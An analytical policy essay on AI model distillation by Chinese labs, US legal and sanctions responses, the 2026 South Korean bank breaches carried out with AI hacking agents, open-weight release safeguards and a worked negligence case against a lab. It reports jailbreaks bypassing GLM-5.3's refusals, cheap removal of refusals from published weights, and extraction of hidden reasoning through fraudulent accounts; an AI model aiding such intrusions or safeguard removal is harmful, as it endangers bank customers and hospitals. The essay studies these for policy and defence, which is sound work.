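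By that standard, state support for Chinese AI companies does not make the state responsible for distillation without evidence that officials directed it. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November 2026 that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the intelligence services, but that isn't evidence that officials ordered the distillation. Showing that the Chinese military later used a model that a company had trained on Claude's answers would not be enough either.

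A state can also become responsible for an act after the event by adopting it as its own. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going. The International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. China's commerce ministry has defended distillation in general but calls the accusations groundless, and it can hardly adopt conduct that it doesn't admit took place.

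Even if an act of copying were attributable to the Chinese state, the United States would have to identify an obligation that the act breached. No general rule of international law clearly forbids commercial spying, so two narrower commitments matter more.

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the American and Chinese ones, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A later UN group explained in 2021 that a state which learns of such activity should take reasonable steps to end it, but doesn't have to monitor all activity on its networks. The 2015 group also wrote that governments should substantiate accusations against other states, which helps Beijing, since Washington has published so little of its evidence.

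The other is a promise Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. It fits the present dispute better than the UN norm because it is about business secrets, but it is a political promise that no court can enforce.

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said the distillation campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The table shows how much that would establish if true.

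| Test | What someone would have to show | What official awareness would add |
|---|---|---|
| State organ | The copiers were part of the government | Nothing |
| Direction or control | Officials directed the copying itself | Very little, since people can know about an act without directing it |
| Later adoption | The government embraced the copying as its own | Nothing, while Beijing denies the accusations |
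| UN norm on territory | The government knew of an internationally wrongful act and failed to take reasonable steps | The knowledge, but not the wrongful act |
| 2015 promise | The government knowingly supported theft for commercial gain | The knowledge, but neither the support nor the theft |

The last two rows are the difficult ones. Most rules of international law bind states, not companies, so a start-up probably cannot commit an internationally wrongful act by breaking Anthropic's terms. Some lawyers would extend the UN norm to private acts that would be wrongful if a state did them, but they would still need to show that distillation is such an act. Whether the 2015 promise applies depends on the word "theft", which describes extracting hidden reasoning much better than collecting ordinary answers.

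"Likely" also leaves room for doubt. On the scale that American intelligence agencies use, it means a probability of roughly 55–80%. If the three agencies followed that scale, they accepted a roughly 20–45% chance that they were wrong. The phrase doesn't identify who in the government knew, either. If a city official had heard that a local start-up used Claude, that would be weak evidence that the leadership in Beijing knew.

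The agencies could have made a stronger point from the public record. On April 24 the State Department sent Beijing a formal message about distillation, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. From then on, China's government knew of the allegation, whether or not it believed it. Anthropic dates the largest campaigns it has reported to the following three months. It is therefore reasonable to ask what Beijing did in response. Nothing public suggests that it investigated, though it is unclear how much evidence the Americans gave it.

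On the public evidence, the copying is not an act of the Chinese state. China's government still bears some responsibility for preventing it, because it can question the companies' staff and close resellers that operate from its territory, and no American lab can do either. That duty should be clear, but the Chinese and American governments haven't agreed which kinds of distillation are wrong. A rule requiring each government to stop its companies from breaking rivals' terms of service would bind Washington too, and American labs also distil one another's models. The use of stolen payment cards and forged identity documents is a better place to start. It is already a crime in China, so Beijing could act against it without conceding anything about distillation.

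### The White House memorandum

The US government's formal response began with NSTM-4, a memorandum Kratsios signed on April 23, 2026. It accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices for defence. It also said it would "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable.

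Kratsios accepted that legitimate distillation is essential to the AI industry. He also warned that illicit distillers could remove safeguards meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Raising that concern alongside national security is odd, and it makes it easier for Chinese writers to call the policy political.

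The first three commitments require little of anyone outside the United States. The fourth is only a promise to consider penalties. Just Security acknowledges that sceptics doubt any will follow, given the long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered going further. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the names of recent attackers in an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. The bill would then allow but not require the President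 to freeze their American property and forbid Americans to deal with them.

The bill defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model. Officials may infer the copier's purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of the requests and the use of coordinated accounts.

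The third circumstance has drawn the most criticism. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. Under the bill, a lab could widen the reach of federal sanctions by changing its terms. She would limit this circumstance to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

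The bill's other definitions make the problem worse. An "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, although the bill's supporters talk mainly about China. A student in Paris who paid for one Claude account and trained a small model on the answers could therefore be put on a public list of attackers. The bill's penalties apply only to foreigners, so an American who did the same could not be listed. The Chinese government's complaint about double standards is fair on this point.

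| Conduct | Bill as introduced | Maldonado's narrower test |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab collects millions of answers through thousands of false accounts | Covered | Covered |
| A student in Paris breaks the terms with one honest account | Covered | Not covered |
| An American company trains on a rival's answers against its terms | An attack, but no listing or sanctions | Not covered |
| A Chinese company buys transcripts of other people's exchanges | Unclear, because it sends no prompts itself | Unclear |

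Researchers can't rely on future officials to use good sense, even if the State Department is unlikely to pursue the student. The narrower test would also lose little, since every large campaign that Anthropic has described in detail involved fraudulent accounts or tricks to extract hidden reasoning. A better draft would add those tricks to Maldonado's test and no longer count a breach of terms on its own. It should also address bought transcripts, which SenseTime allegedly used and neither version clearly covers.

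Maldonado also worries about the evidence, because the government would probably rely on what the labs told it, and the labs compete with the companies they accuse. She wants a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, with sources and methods kept secret where necessary. That seems like the minimum a government should offer before publicly calling someone an attacker.

The timetable looks like a drafting mistake. The committee that manages the Entity List would have to vote within 210 days on whether to add the attackers, but only those who attacked after the first assessment was complete. If officials took the full 180 days to finish that assessment, the vote would cover at most 30 days of activity and miss every campaign from 2024 to 2026. The President's power to freeze property would cover earlier campaigns.

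The bill doesn't seem to have become law by early December 2026. Just Security wrote that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Like the AI Cyber Defense Act, it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January.

### The House committees' report

The two House committees published their November report after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. They asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for documents and received classified briefings. They compared Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American carriers kept buying Huawei equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

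The committees found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They drew partly on the September advisory, so their finding is not fully independent of it. The evidence on how much distillation contributed to this progress remains mixed.

According to the same finding, American firms also help supply the data that trains Chinese models, which complicates the division of blame. Data that a Chinese lab buys from a willing American seller is not stolen, and the more of it there is, the less of China's progress needs to be attributed to distillation. Congress could restrict these sales without Beijing's help, because the sellers are subject to American law. It would be inconsistent to sanction Moonshot for taking training data from one American company while allowing another to sell training data to it.

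The committees make recommendations under five headings. They want the United States to build a competitive open-weight alternative, find out where Chinese models are already running, share warnings and strengthen defences, penalise illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. Most of the advice is about what Americans should do at home. Of roughly a dozen pages, about five cover warnings and defences, and only about one covers penalties.

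### Has anyone been punished for distillation?

No company seems to have been sanctioned or put on the Entity List for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the US government had taken no such step against any Chinese open-weight developer. The measures since then have been for other reasons.

DeepSeek came closest to being put on the US Entity List. In June a panel of several government departments approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Even that listing would not have been for copying a model's capabilities, since the reason was DeepSeek's support for China's armed forces and spies, according to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted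 DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*.

In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over Linwei Ding's theft of Google's files. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had first applied in February, to a Russian broker (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The same week, the ministry protested an American order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. Washington justified the order on grounds of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

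In late November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited the risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to forbidden users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't say any diversion had happened.

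If a significant risk is enough to put a company on the list, the department could probably list Moonshot for distillation on the evidence it says it already has. It wouldn't need to prove a crime or show that China's government was involved. The administration could also try to apply the law against trade secret theft to the extraction of hidden reasoning. It therefore seems to have decided against penalties, perhaps in the same decision as in June, rather than to lack the power to impose them without Congress.

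### Would sanctions deter anyone?

The Just Security article makes the best case for sanctions. Labs can block a distiller's accounts, but the distiller loses very little and tries again. Only a government can heavily penalize the attempt itself. The article favors optional sanctions over automatic ones because the President can then offer to withhold them if a company stops distilling and makes commitments that others can verify. A public list and regular assessments would keep up the pressure in the meantime.

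The threat of a listing deters distillation only if companies think it is likely enough to be carried out. If distillation saves a developer $50 million and a listing would cost it $500 million, the developer has reason to stop only if it thinks the chance of being listed is above 10%. Threats become less credible with each month that passes without a penalty. Bessent made his threat in July and the agencies named six companies in September, but by December none had been punished for distillation.

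The threat also has to involve something the company hasn't already lost. Anthropic says Zhipu was distilling Claude in June and July 2026, but putting Zhipu on the Entity List for that would add nothing, because it has been there since January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military. Freezing a company's American property would go further, but a Chinese start-up may have little.

Moonshot has more to lose, because it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it is cut off from computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would be a serious penalty for distilling, but on November 19 the Commerce Department began requiring licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, whether or not they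 distil. A company that expects to lose its access anyway gains nothing by stopping. The United States could offer licences to companies that stop, though that would weaken a rule it adopted for other reasons.

The labs' own defences may have achieved more than the threats. The Business Times also reports that Zhipu has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights, partly because safeguards against distillation have become more effective. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week. If the claim is right, copying mattered more to Zhipu than Chinese officials admit, and labs can do more to prevent it than supporters of sanctions acknowledge.

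Sanctions would also hurt bystanders. Just Security accepts that cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and that a freeze on dealings with a Chinese lab would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open models. Sanctions on Moonshot would affect Anysphere in this way. Licences and transition periods could soften the effect. Because sanctions couldn't recall K3's weights, any developer outside the United States could go on using whatever K3 had learned from Claude.

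## The 2026 South Korean bank breaches and the release of open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals can use them as freely as honest companies can. The hacker behind several of the South Korean breaches in September and October 2026 used models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that American officials accuse of copying from American models. The hacker and the banks bear most of the responsibility for the harm. DeepSeek and the maker of the hacking tool may share some of it, but no public evidence shows that anything copied from an American model contributed to the breaches.

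### The losses and the suspect

By October 6 the breaches had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 people affected and Shinhan Bank about 25,000, while KB Kookmin Bank lost 119 customers' records and Hana Bank 89. The total later rose to about 100,000.

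Park (2026) reports in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* that the stolen data included names, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits. The country's chief financial regulator saw no sign that the hackers had taken anything they could use directly to make payments. The larger danger is fraud, because a caller who knows someone's income and loan limit can convincingly pose as a bank.

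Customers may also have moved their money. Park (2026) reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, between September 30 and October 11. Some of that decline could be ordinary movement after the end of a quarter.

CrowdStrike found the hacker's AI chat logs in open folders on servers the hacker controlled. It had moderate confidence that the hacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that in one session the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, but had earlier entered a birth date that would make the person 19. These details may be invented, and *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike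 could not firmly link them to the hacker.

Police expanded their team from 28 investigators to 43, adding specialists in forensics and international cooperation (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*). Their chances of solving the case don't look good, since 16 of the 18 suspected foreign attacks on Korean financial firms since 2024 remained unsolved in October, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). Police seem to have made no arrests by early December.

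### What the banks and regulators got wrong

On October 19 members of parliament questioned the heads of the five largest banks. Shinhan took more than 15 hours to notice it had been attacked and Hana took nearly 42, according to figures in 임 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 4년 만에 모인 5대 은행장…해킹 사과·이자 장사 해명 '진땀' [종합]*. One lawmaker said attackers first struck KB on September 27 and took 81 customers' data in another attack two days later. If KB had blocked the attackers after the first attack, it might have avoided about two-thirds of its losses. The lawmaker also raised suspicions that someone at KB had deleted records and ordered a cover-up. KB's chief executive said he had neither given such an order nor heard of one.

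라 (2026), in *한병도 "5대 은행 해킹, AI 탓으로만 돌릴 수 없어"*, reports that Han Byung-do, the ruling party's leader in parliament, said the banks could not simply blame AI. He said they had left unfixed some of the weaknesses that their own test attacks had revealed. A governing party has reason to direct anger at banks, but the head of the Financial Services Commission also admitted that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". 최 (2026), in *'자율시정·점검'만 강조한 금융당국…금융권 해킹 책임론 번지나*, reports criticism that regulators had relied on verbal warnings and left firms to correct themselves.

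The best evidence that basic precautions could have prevented much of the harm comes from Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, which had no confirmed leaks. Another regulator, Lee Chan-jin, credited them with getting the basics right. Woori used several forms of authentication, and NongHyup kept few of its systems open to the outside, according to 임 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이찬진 "금융권 외부 노출 시스템 전수조사 다시 지시"*. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the hacker may not have tried as hard to break into them. But money alone doesn't explain the difference, since NongHyup spent only 53% of its security budget the year before, less than KB's 58%.

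Lee Chan-jin's agency is examining whether the chief executives failed in their own duty to supervise security. He expected this to be the first hacking case to address that question, according to 임 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이찬진 "은행권 해킹사고, CEO 책임 검토 사안"*.

### Following the chain backwards

The table runs from the banks back to the American labs. Its last column is a rough judgement based on the public evidence, not on the legal tests of causation.

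| Party | What it knew or could have foreseen | What it could have done | Would the breaches have happened without its part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Some of their own weaknesses | Fixed them, exposed fewer systems, reacted sooner | Probably not on this scale |
| Hacker | That the break-ins were illegal | Not attacked | No |
| ARTEX's developer | That a tool for testing defences could also help criminals | Kept the code private or vetted users | Probably, but more slowly |
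| DeepSeek, which made the main model | That hackers would try to misuse it | Trained stronger refusals; monitored users of its own service | Probably, with another model |
| DeepSeek, as an alleged copier | That a copy might lack the original's safeguards | Not copied, or built better safeguards itself | Very probably |
| American labs it allegedly copied | That distillation was happening | Protected their outputs sooner | Very probably |

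ARTEX is a tool that connects to AI models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek and directs them to test a network for weaknesses. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer who uses the name Autumn, published the code in 2026. The project's page told users not to run it against live systems, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). But the developer added a ban on malicious use only after news of the breaches, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 정's *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (2026).

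*한국 금융권 해킹에 악용된 '아르텍스'···개발자, 공개·업데이트 중단* (한, 2026) reports that ARTEX's developer stopped public updates on October 8 and disclaimed responsibility for illegal use. This came too late to limit who had the tool. *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* (김 and 최, 2026) reports that hundreds of servers around the world were already running it. Existing copies still work. Later that month, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another group using ARTEX with a DeepSeek model against several high-value targets.

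Security professionals have long shared testing tools that criminals also use, so publishing one does not by itself make a developer blameworthy. Blame also depends on how much ARTEX added to what the attacker could already do. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the case was significant because AI let one person attack many organisations in a short time. ARTEX therefore probably did more to increase the number of victims than to make any single break-in possible.

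*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the hacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Press reports don't make clear whether the hacker downloaded the model's weights or used a hosted version. DeepSeek could have intervened only if it hosted the model, and in that case its decision to publish the weights would not have contributed to the harm. The hacker also had Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, so losing one model would probably not have stopped the campaign.

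The hacker used Grok and Claude Code, which connects American companies to the case more directly than distillation does. Claims Journal reports that the hacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. But the hacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok through Claude Code, so Claude may not have received that request. If it did, Anthropic had a chance to notice. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

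### The missing evidence of copying

Abilities copied from American models could have contributed to the breaches only if DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash, or a model it was built on, on American models' answers, and that training made V4.1-Flash noticeably better at hacking. It would also have to be true that the hacker needed the improvement and that no other available model was good enough.

The first condition is plausible. Anthropic says DeepSeek collected more than 12 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July 2026, but nobody has publicly shown that any of those exchanges were used to train V4.1-Flash, and the American agencies' advisory linked DeepSeek's copying to its older R1 and V3 models. There is no public evidence for the other three conditions, and the hacker's access to other models counts against the last.

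Suppose, for illustration, that the four conditions have chances of 80%, 50%, 30% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then less than 4%. A strong case that DeepSeek copied Claude would therefore still leave a weak case that the copying harmed Korean bank customers.

In their November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's China committee call South Korea "an early warning", shortly after accusing Chinese developers of using stolen American capabilities. The breaches are a fair warning about criminals with AI tools, but they are not evidence that distillation makes such crimes possible. Based on what is public, the American labs don't deserve blame for these thefts just because their models were copied.

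### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

Zhipu's part in the breaches is also unclear, because CrowdStrike's reported findings don't show what GLM-5.3 contributed. Still, GLM-5.3 is a stronger case than DeepSeek's model for asking what a publisher of weights is responsible for, because Zhipu delayed publishing the weights for safety reasons when it announced the model in August 2026. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay that way, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

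Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the trained refusals necessarily come with the published weights.

Those refusals seem weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Even at 64%, an attacker who made three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic hosts Claude and can screen requests separately, so this comparison partly reflects the difference between hosted and published models.

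Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has accused it of distillation. They also found that GLM-5.3, like the Mythos Preview model that Anthropic had restricted five months earlier, was strong at turning software flaws into complete working attacks without human help. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave this some independent support on September 17, when it judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. That judgment compares GLM-5.3 only with other open models, so it doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview overall.

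According to the House committees, removing the refusals altogether takes only "a few thousand dollars in compute". That cost might discourage a hobbyist, but once one person has paid it, they can share the altered weights with others. Zhipu can't recall the copies, just as Meta couldn't recall the leaked LLaMA weights.

### What a publisher could do before release

A developer can't correct its mistakes after it publishes a model's weights, so most proposals concern what it should do beforehand. One is that it should test the model with the changes a criminal could make. The developer should remove the model's refusals, train it further on dangerous tasks, and then measure how much it helps an attacker compared with models that are already available. Testing whether the published version refuses dangerous requests is of limited use if someone can easily remove the refusals.

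OpenAI did something like this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained them to be as capable as it could in biology and hacking, and found that they still fell short of its hosted model o3. Such a test can miss abilities that better tools bring out later, but it is still reasonable to ask for one from a company that can afford to train a leading model. Outside testers could check the result. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 after the weights were public, so it could warn people but not affect the decision to release the model.

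Another proposal is tamper resistance, which means making safeguards harder to remove. Some researchers have trained models to resist later attempts to restore dangerous abilities, but attackers have often defeated these defences by changing how they retrain the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, although it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

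This approach is harder to apply to hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program, so a developer that removed everything useful to hackers would also make its model worse at programming. For a model like GLM-5.3, tamper resistance could make an attacker's work harder, but a publisher shouldn't rely on it to make an otherwise dangerous release safe.

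A staged release would give defenders access first. The developer hosts the model, lets selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws, and publishes the weights later if the risk has fallen enough. Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's weights, but it has given trusted defenders restricted access to the model. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

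Finding flaws takes less time than fixing them everywhere. Zhipu's delay seems to have lasted about a month at most. Going by the Verizon figures that Michael Coates gave Congress, organisations would have fixed only about a quarter of the known flaws in exposed devices in that time. A fixed delay may therefore achieve little. It would be better to set conditions for release in advance, such as repairs to the most widely used software, and to explain publicly why the weights are now safe enough to publish. Zhipu recognised the danger and waited, so it is fair to expect that explanation from it.

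### The case against restricting open models

Opponents argue that restrictions focus on the wrong part of the problem, and the Korean breaches give them a good example. The hacker used Grok as well as Chinese models, and the regulator said basic precautions had kept two large banks safe. The hacker also had GLM-5.3, the strongest open model in CAISI's assessment, but relied mainly on DeepSeek's. This suggests that the campaign did not depend on the most dangerous published model.

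Restrictions could also hurt defenders. South Korea's network separation rules limit how banks connect their internal systems to outside services, and regulators have been discussing since June whether to relax them so that banks can use AI for security. A bank can run an open-weight model entirely on its own computers, even where the rules might forbid a hosted model. Fasano and colleagues criticise Zhipu's safeguards but accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

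The argument about competition is also strong. The House committees found that American businesses adopt Chinese open models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading ones, and that the United States lacks a competitive alternative. If Washington restricted only American publishers, more American businesses would turn to companies like Zhipu, which Washington has much less power to regulate. That supply might also be unreliable. The committees write that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

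These are good reasons not to restrict open models in general, but they are less persuasive against a duty to test the few models that would give attackers a large new advantage, and to delay the release of any that fail. A bank that needed 42 hours to notice an intruder is unlikely to use a new model for defence before criminals use it to attack. Staged release would also preserve much of the benefit to defenders, as long as the early users include ordinary banks and small software projects as well as large technology companies.

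Such a duty would reduce competition somewhat, because smaller developers would find the tests harder to afford. A government could limit this effect by paying for tests and exempting models that are clearly no more dangerous than existing open ones. Other countries would still need to adopt similar rules, because a criminal in Guangdong or anywhere else can download weights released in any country that allows it.

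## A negligence claim against a lab, worked through

Victims of an attack with a stolen or copied AI model can easily find the lab that built the original, even if they never find the attacker. In the United States they would probably sue the lab for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is a tort, a wrong for which victims can claim compensation even without a contract with the wrongdoer. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

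To win, the victims must show that the lab owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. They must also show that no later act broke the legal connection between the breach and the injury, and that their loss is of a kind that courts compensate.

In this invented case, an American lab hosts a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. In the first version, thieves copy the model's weights. In the second, a foreign company uses false accounts to collect millions of the model's answers, trains its own model on them and publishes that model's weights. In both versions, a gang uses the stolen or newly trained model to shut down a Californian hospital chain's computers for nine days. Eleven patients die, and losses reach $2 billion. The patients' families and the hospitals sue the lab in California.

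### Duty

Judges decide whether a duty of care exists, usually for a whole category of cases at once. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that modern courts define the duty broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. But people normally have no duty to prevent someone else's crime. Exceptions include people who have custody of the offender and people who have actively increased the danger.

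The families would argue that the lab increased the danger by building the model and storing it badly. Their best precedent is a lawsuit against the federal government by the widow of Robert Stevens, a Florida photo editor killed by mailed anthrax in 2001. She alleged that the anthrax had come from a federal laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard it against theft. The court didn't decide whether the government had been careless.

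Ramakrishnan cites this case and writes that courts often recognise a duty when a criminal steals something dangerous from the defendant, at least if the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. A model that can shut down a hospital chain seems to meet that standard, but one that can only write marketing copy would not.

The duty is much more doubtful in the second version. The lab still has its weights, and it only sold answers to customers who lied about their identity. Courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences, and the lab would argue that the same reasoning applies to it. The families could reply that a dealer can't see how a car is used after selling it, whereas the lab kept serving these accounts and could watch what they did.

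A judge can also refuse to recognise a duty for policy reasons, even when the harm was foreseeable. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that employers have no duty to keep workers from bringing COVID-19 home to their families, largely because the burden would be too great. A judge might have the same worry about a lab owing a duty to strangers for what other companies' models do after learning from its own.

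Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, wants to make this stage easier for people injured by AI agents that act with little or no supervision. Courts would accept generally that such agents may injure people through malfunction or misuse, and leave the details of each case for later stages. Abungu's main reason is that developers choose designs whose behaviour is hard to predict, so they shouldn't benefit from the unpredictability. This argument is persuasive when an agent goes wrong by itself, but less so when a gang deliberately uses a model for what it does well.

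### Breach

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful form of the Hand formula is

$$B < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of the harm without and with it, and $L$ is the loss. If the inequality holds, the lab should take the precaution.

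Suppose the lab could have spent $40 million a year on software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, and on tight limits on outgoing data. Each probability below is the yearly chance that one kind of thief steals the weights and an attack like the one on the hospitals follows.

| Thief | Without the measure | With the measure | Expected loss avoided | Does it justify $40 million? |
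|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 4% | 1% | 3% × $2 billion = $60 million | Yes |
| A leading state | 5% | 4.8% | 0.2% × $2 billion = $4 million | No |

The state has other ways in, so the measure barely lowers the risk, and the lab isn't negligent for leaving it out unless the potential loss is very large. If the attack could cost more than $20 billion, lowering the risk by even 0.2 percentage points would justify the expense.

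A real lab faces both kinds of thief at once, so the measure would save $64 million a year in expected losses. The lab ought to have it whoever the thief is. A lab that skipped it and lost its weights to a state would have been careless, although its carelessness may not have caused the loss.

Nobody will have such precise figures in court. Under California's standard negligence instructions, jurors have no formula and must decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, so they would hear a good deal about what other labs do. That evidence matters, but Hand had already limited it in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the court found a breach of duty even though going without a radio was common practice, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. An AI lab can't excuse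 weak security just by showing that its competitors' security is equally weak.

But Choi writes that the law wouldn't expect a reasonable developer to use research that isn't yet well established in practice. A lab probably wouldn't be negligent for lacking the experimental hardware that RAND recommended for defending against top-priority operations by states.

The families might therefore argue that the lab shouldn't have built a model it couldn't protect. Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law allows this argument. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who supports stricter liability, thinks courts look only at how carefully someone carries out an activity, not at whether they should have started. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing rulings that a drug can be too harmful to sell at all. He also quotes a British judge who said in a 1951 case that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground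 where it creates a substantial risk to others, though the cricket club won.

Even if a court accepts the argument, the claim is hard to win under the Hand formula. If the model is worth $10 billion a year to the lab and its customers, and there is a 5% chance each year that a state steals it and causes an attack, the attack would have to cause more than $200 billion in harm before the lab ought to give up the model. The argument is weak for the hospital attack, but could be strong for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

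When someone copies a model by training on its outputs, the burden of a precaution includes the inconvenience to honest customers, and the benefit is smaller because the copier can turn to another lab. Suppose stricter checks would cost the lab and its customers a total of $40 million a year and lower the chance of such an attack from 1% to 0.9%, avoiding only $2 million in expected losses. The families would have a stronger claim if they could show that the lab had neglected a cheap repair, such as a $1 million fix for a publicly known method of extracting hidden reasoning.

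### Cause in fact

The victims must next show that the attack would probably not have happened without the lab's carelessness. With the figures above, the missing measure would have prevented three-quarters of the criminal thefts that lead to an attack, which is enough because it is more than half. It would have prevented only 4% of the thefts by a state, so the claim would fail if a state had stolen the weights and passed them to the gang.

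The victims also have to show that the gang used this model and couldn't have done the same with another. A thief runs the weights on private computers, so the lab has no record of what happened. Ramakrishnan points out that the rule on causation can perversely favor a lab that publishes its weights, because victims may have no proof. If the lab had kept the model on its own servers, they could have used its logs against it.

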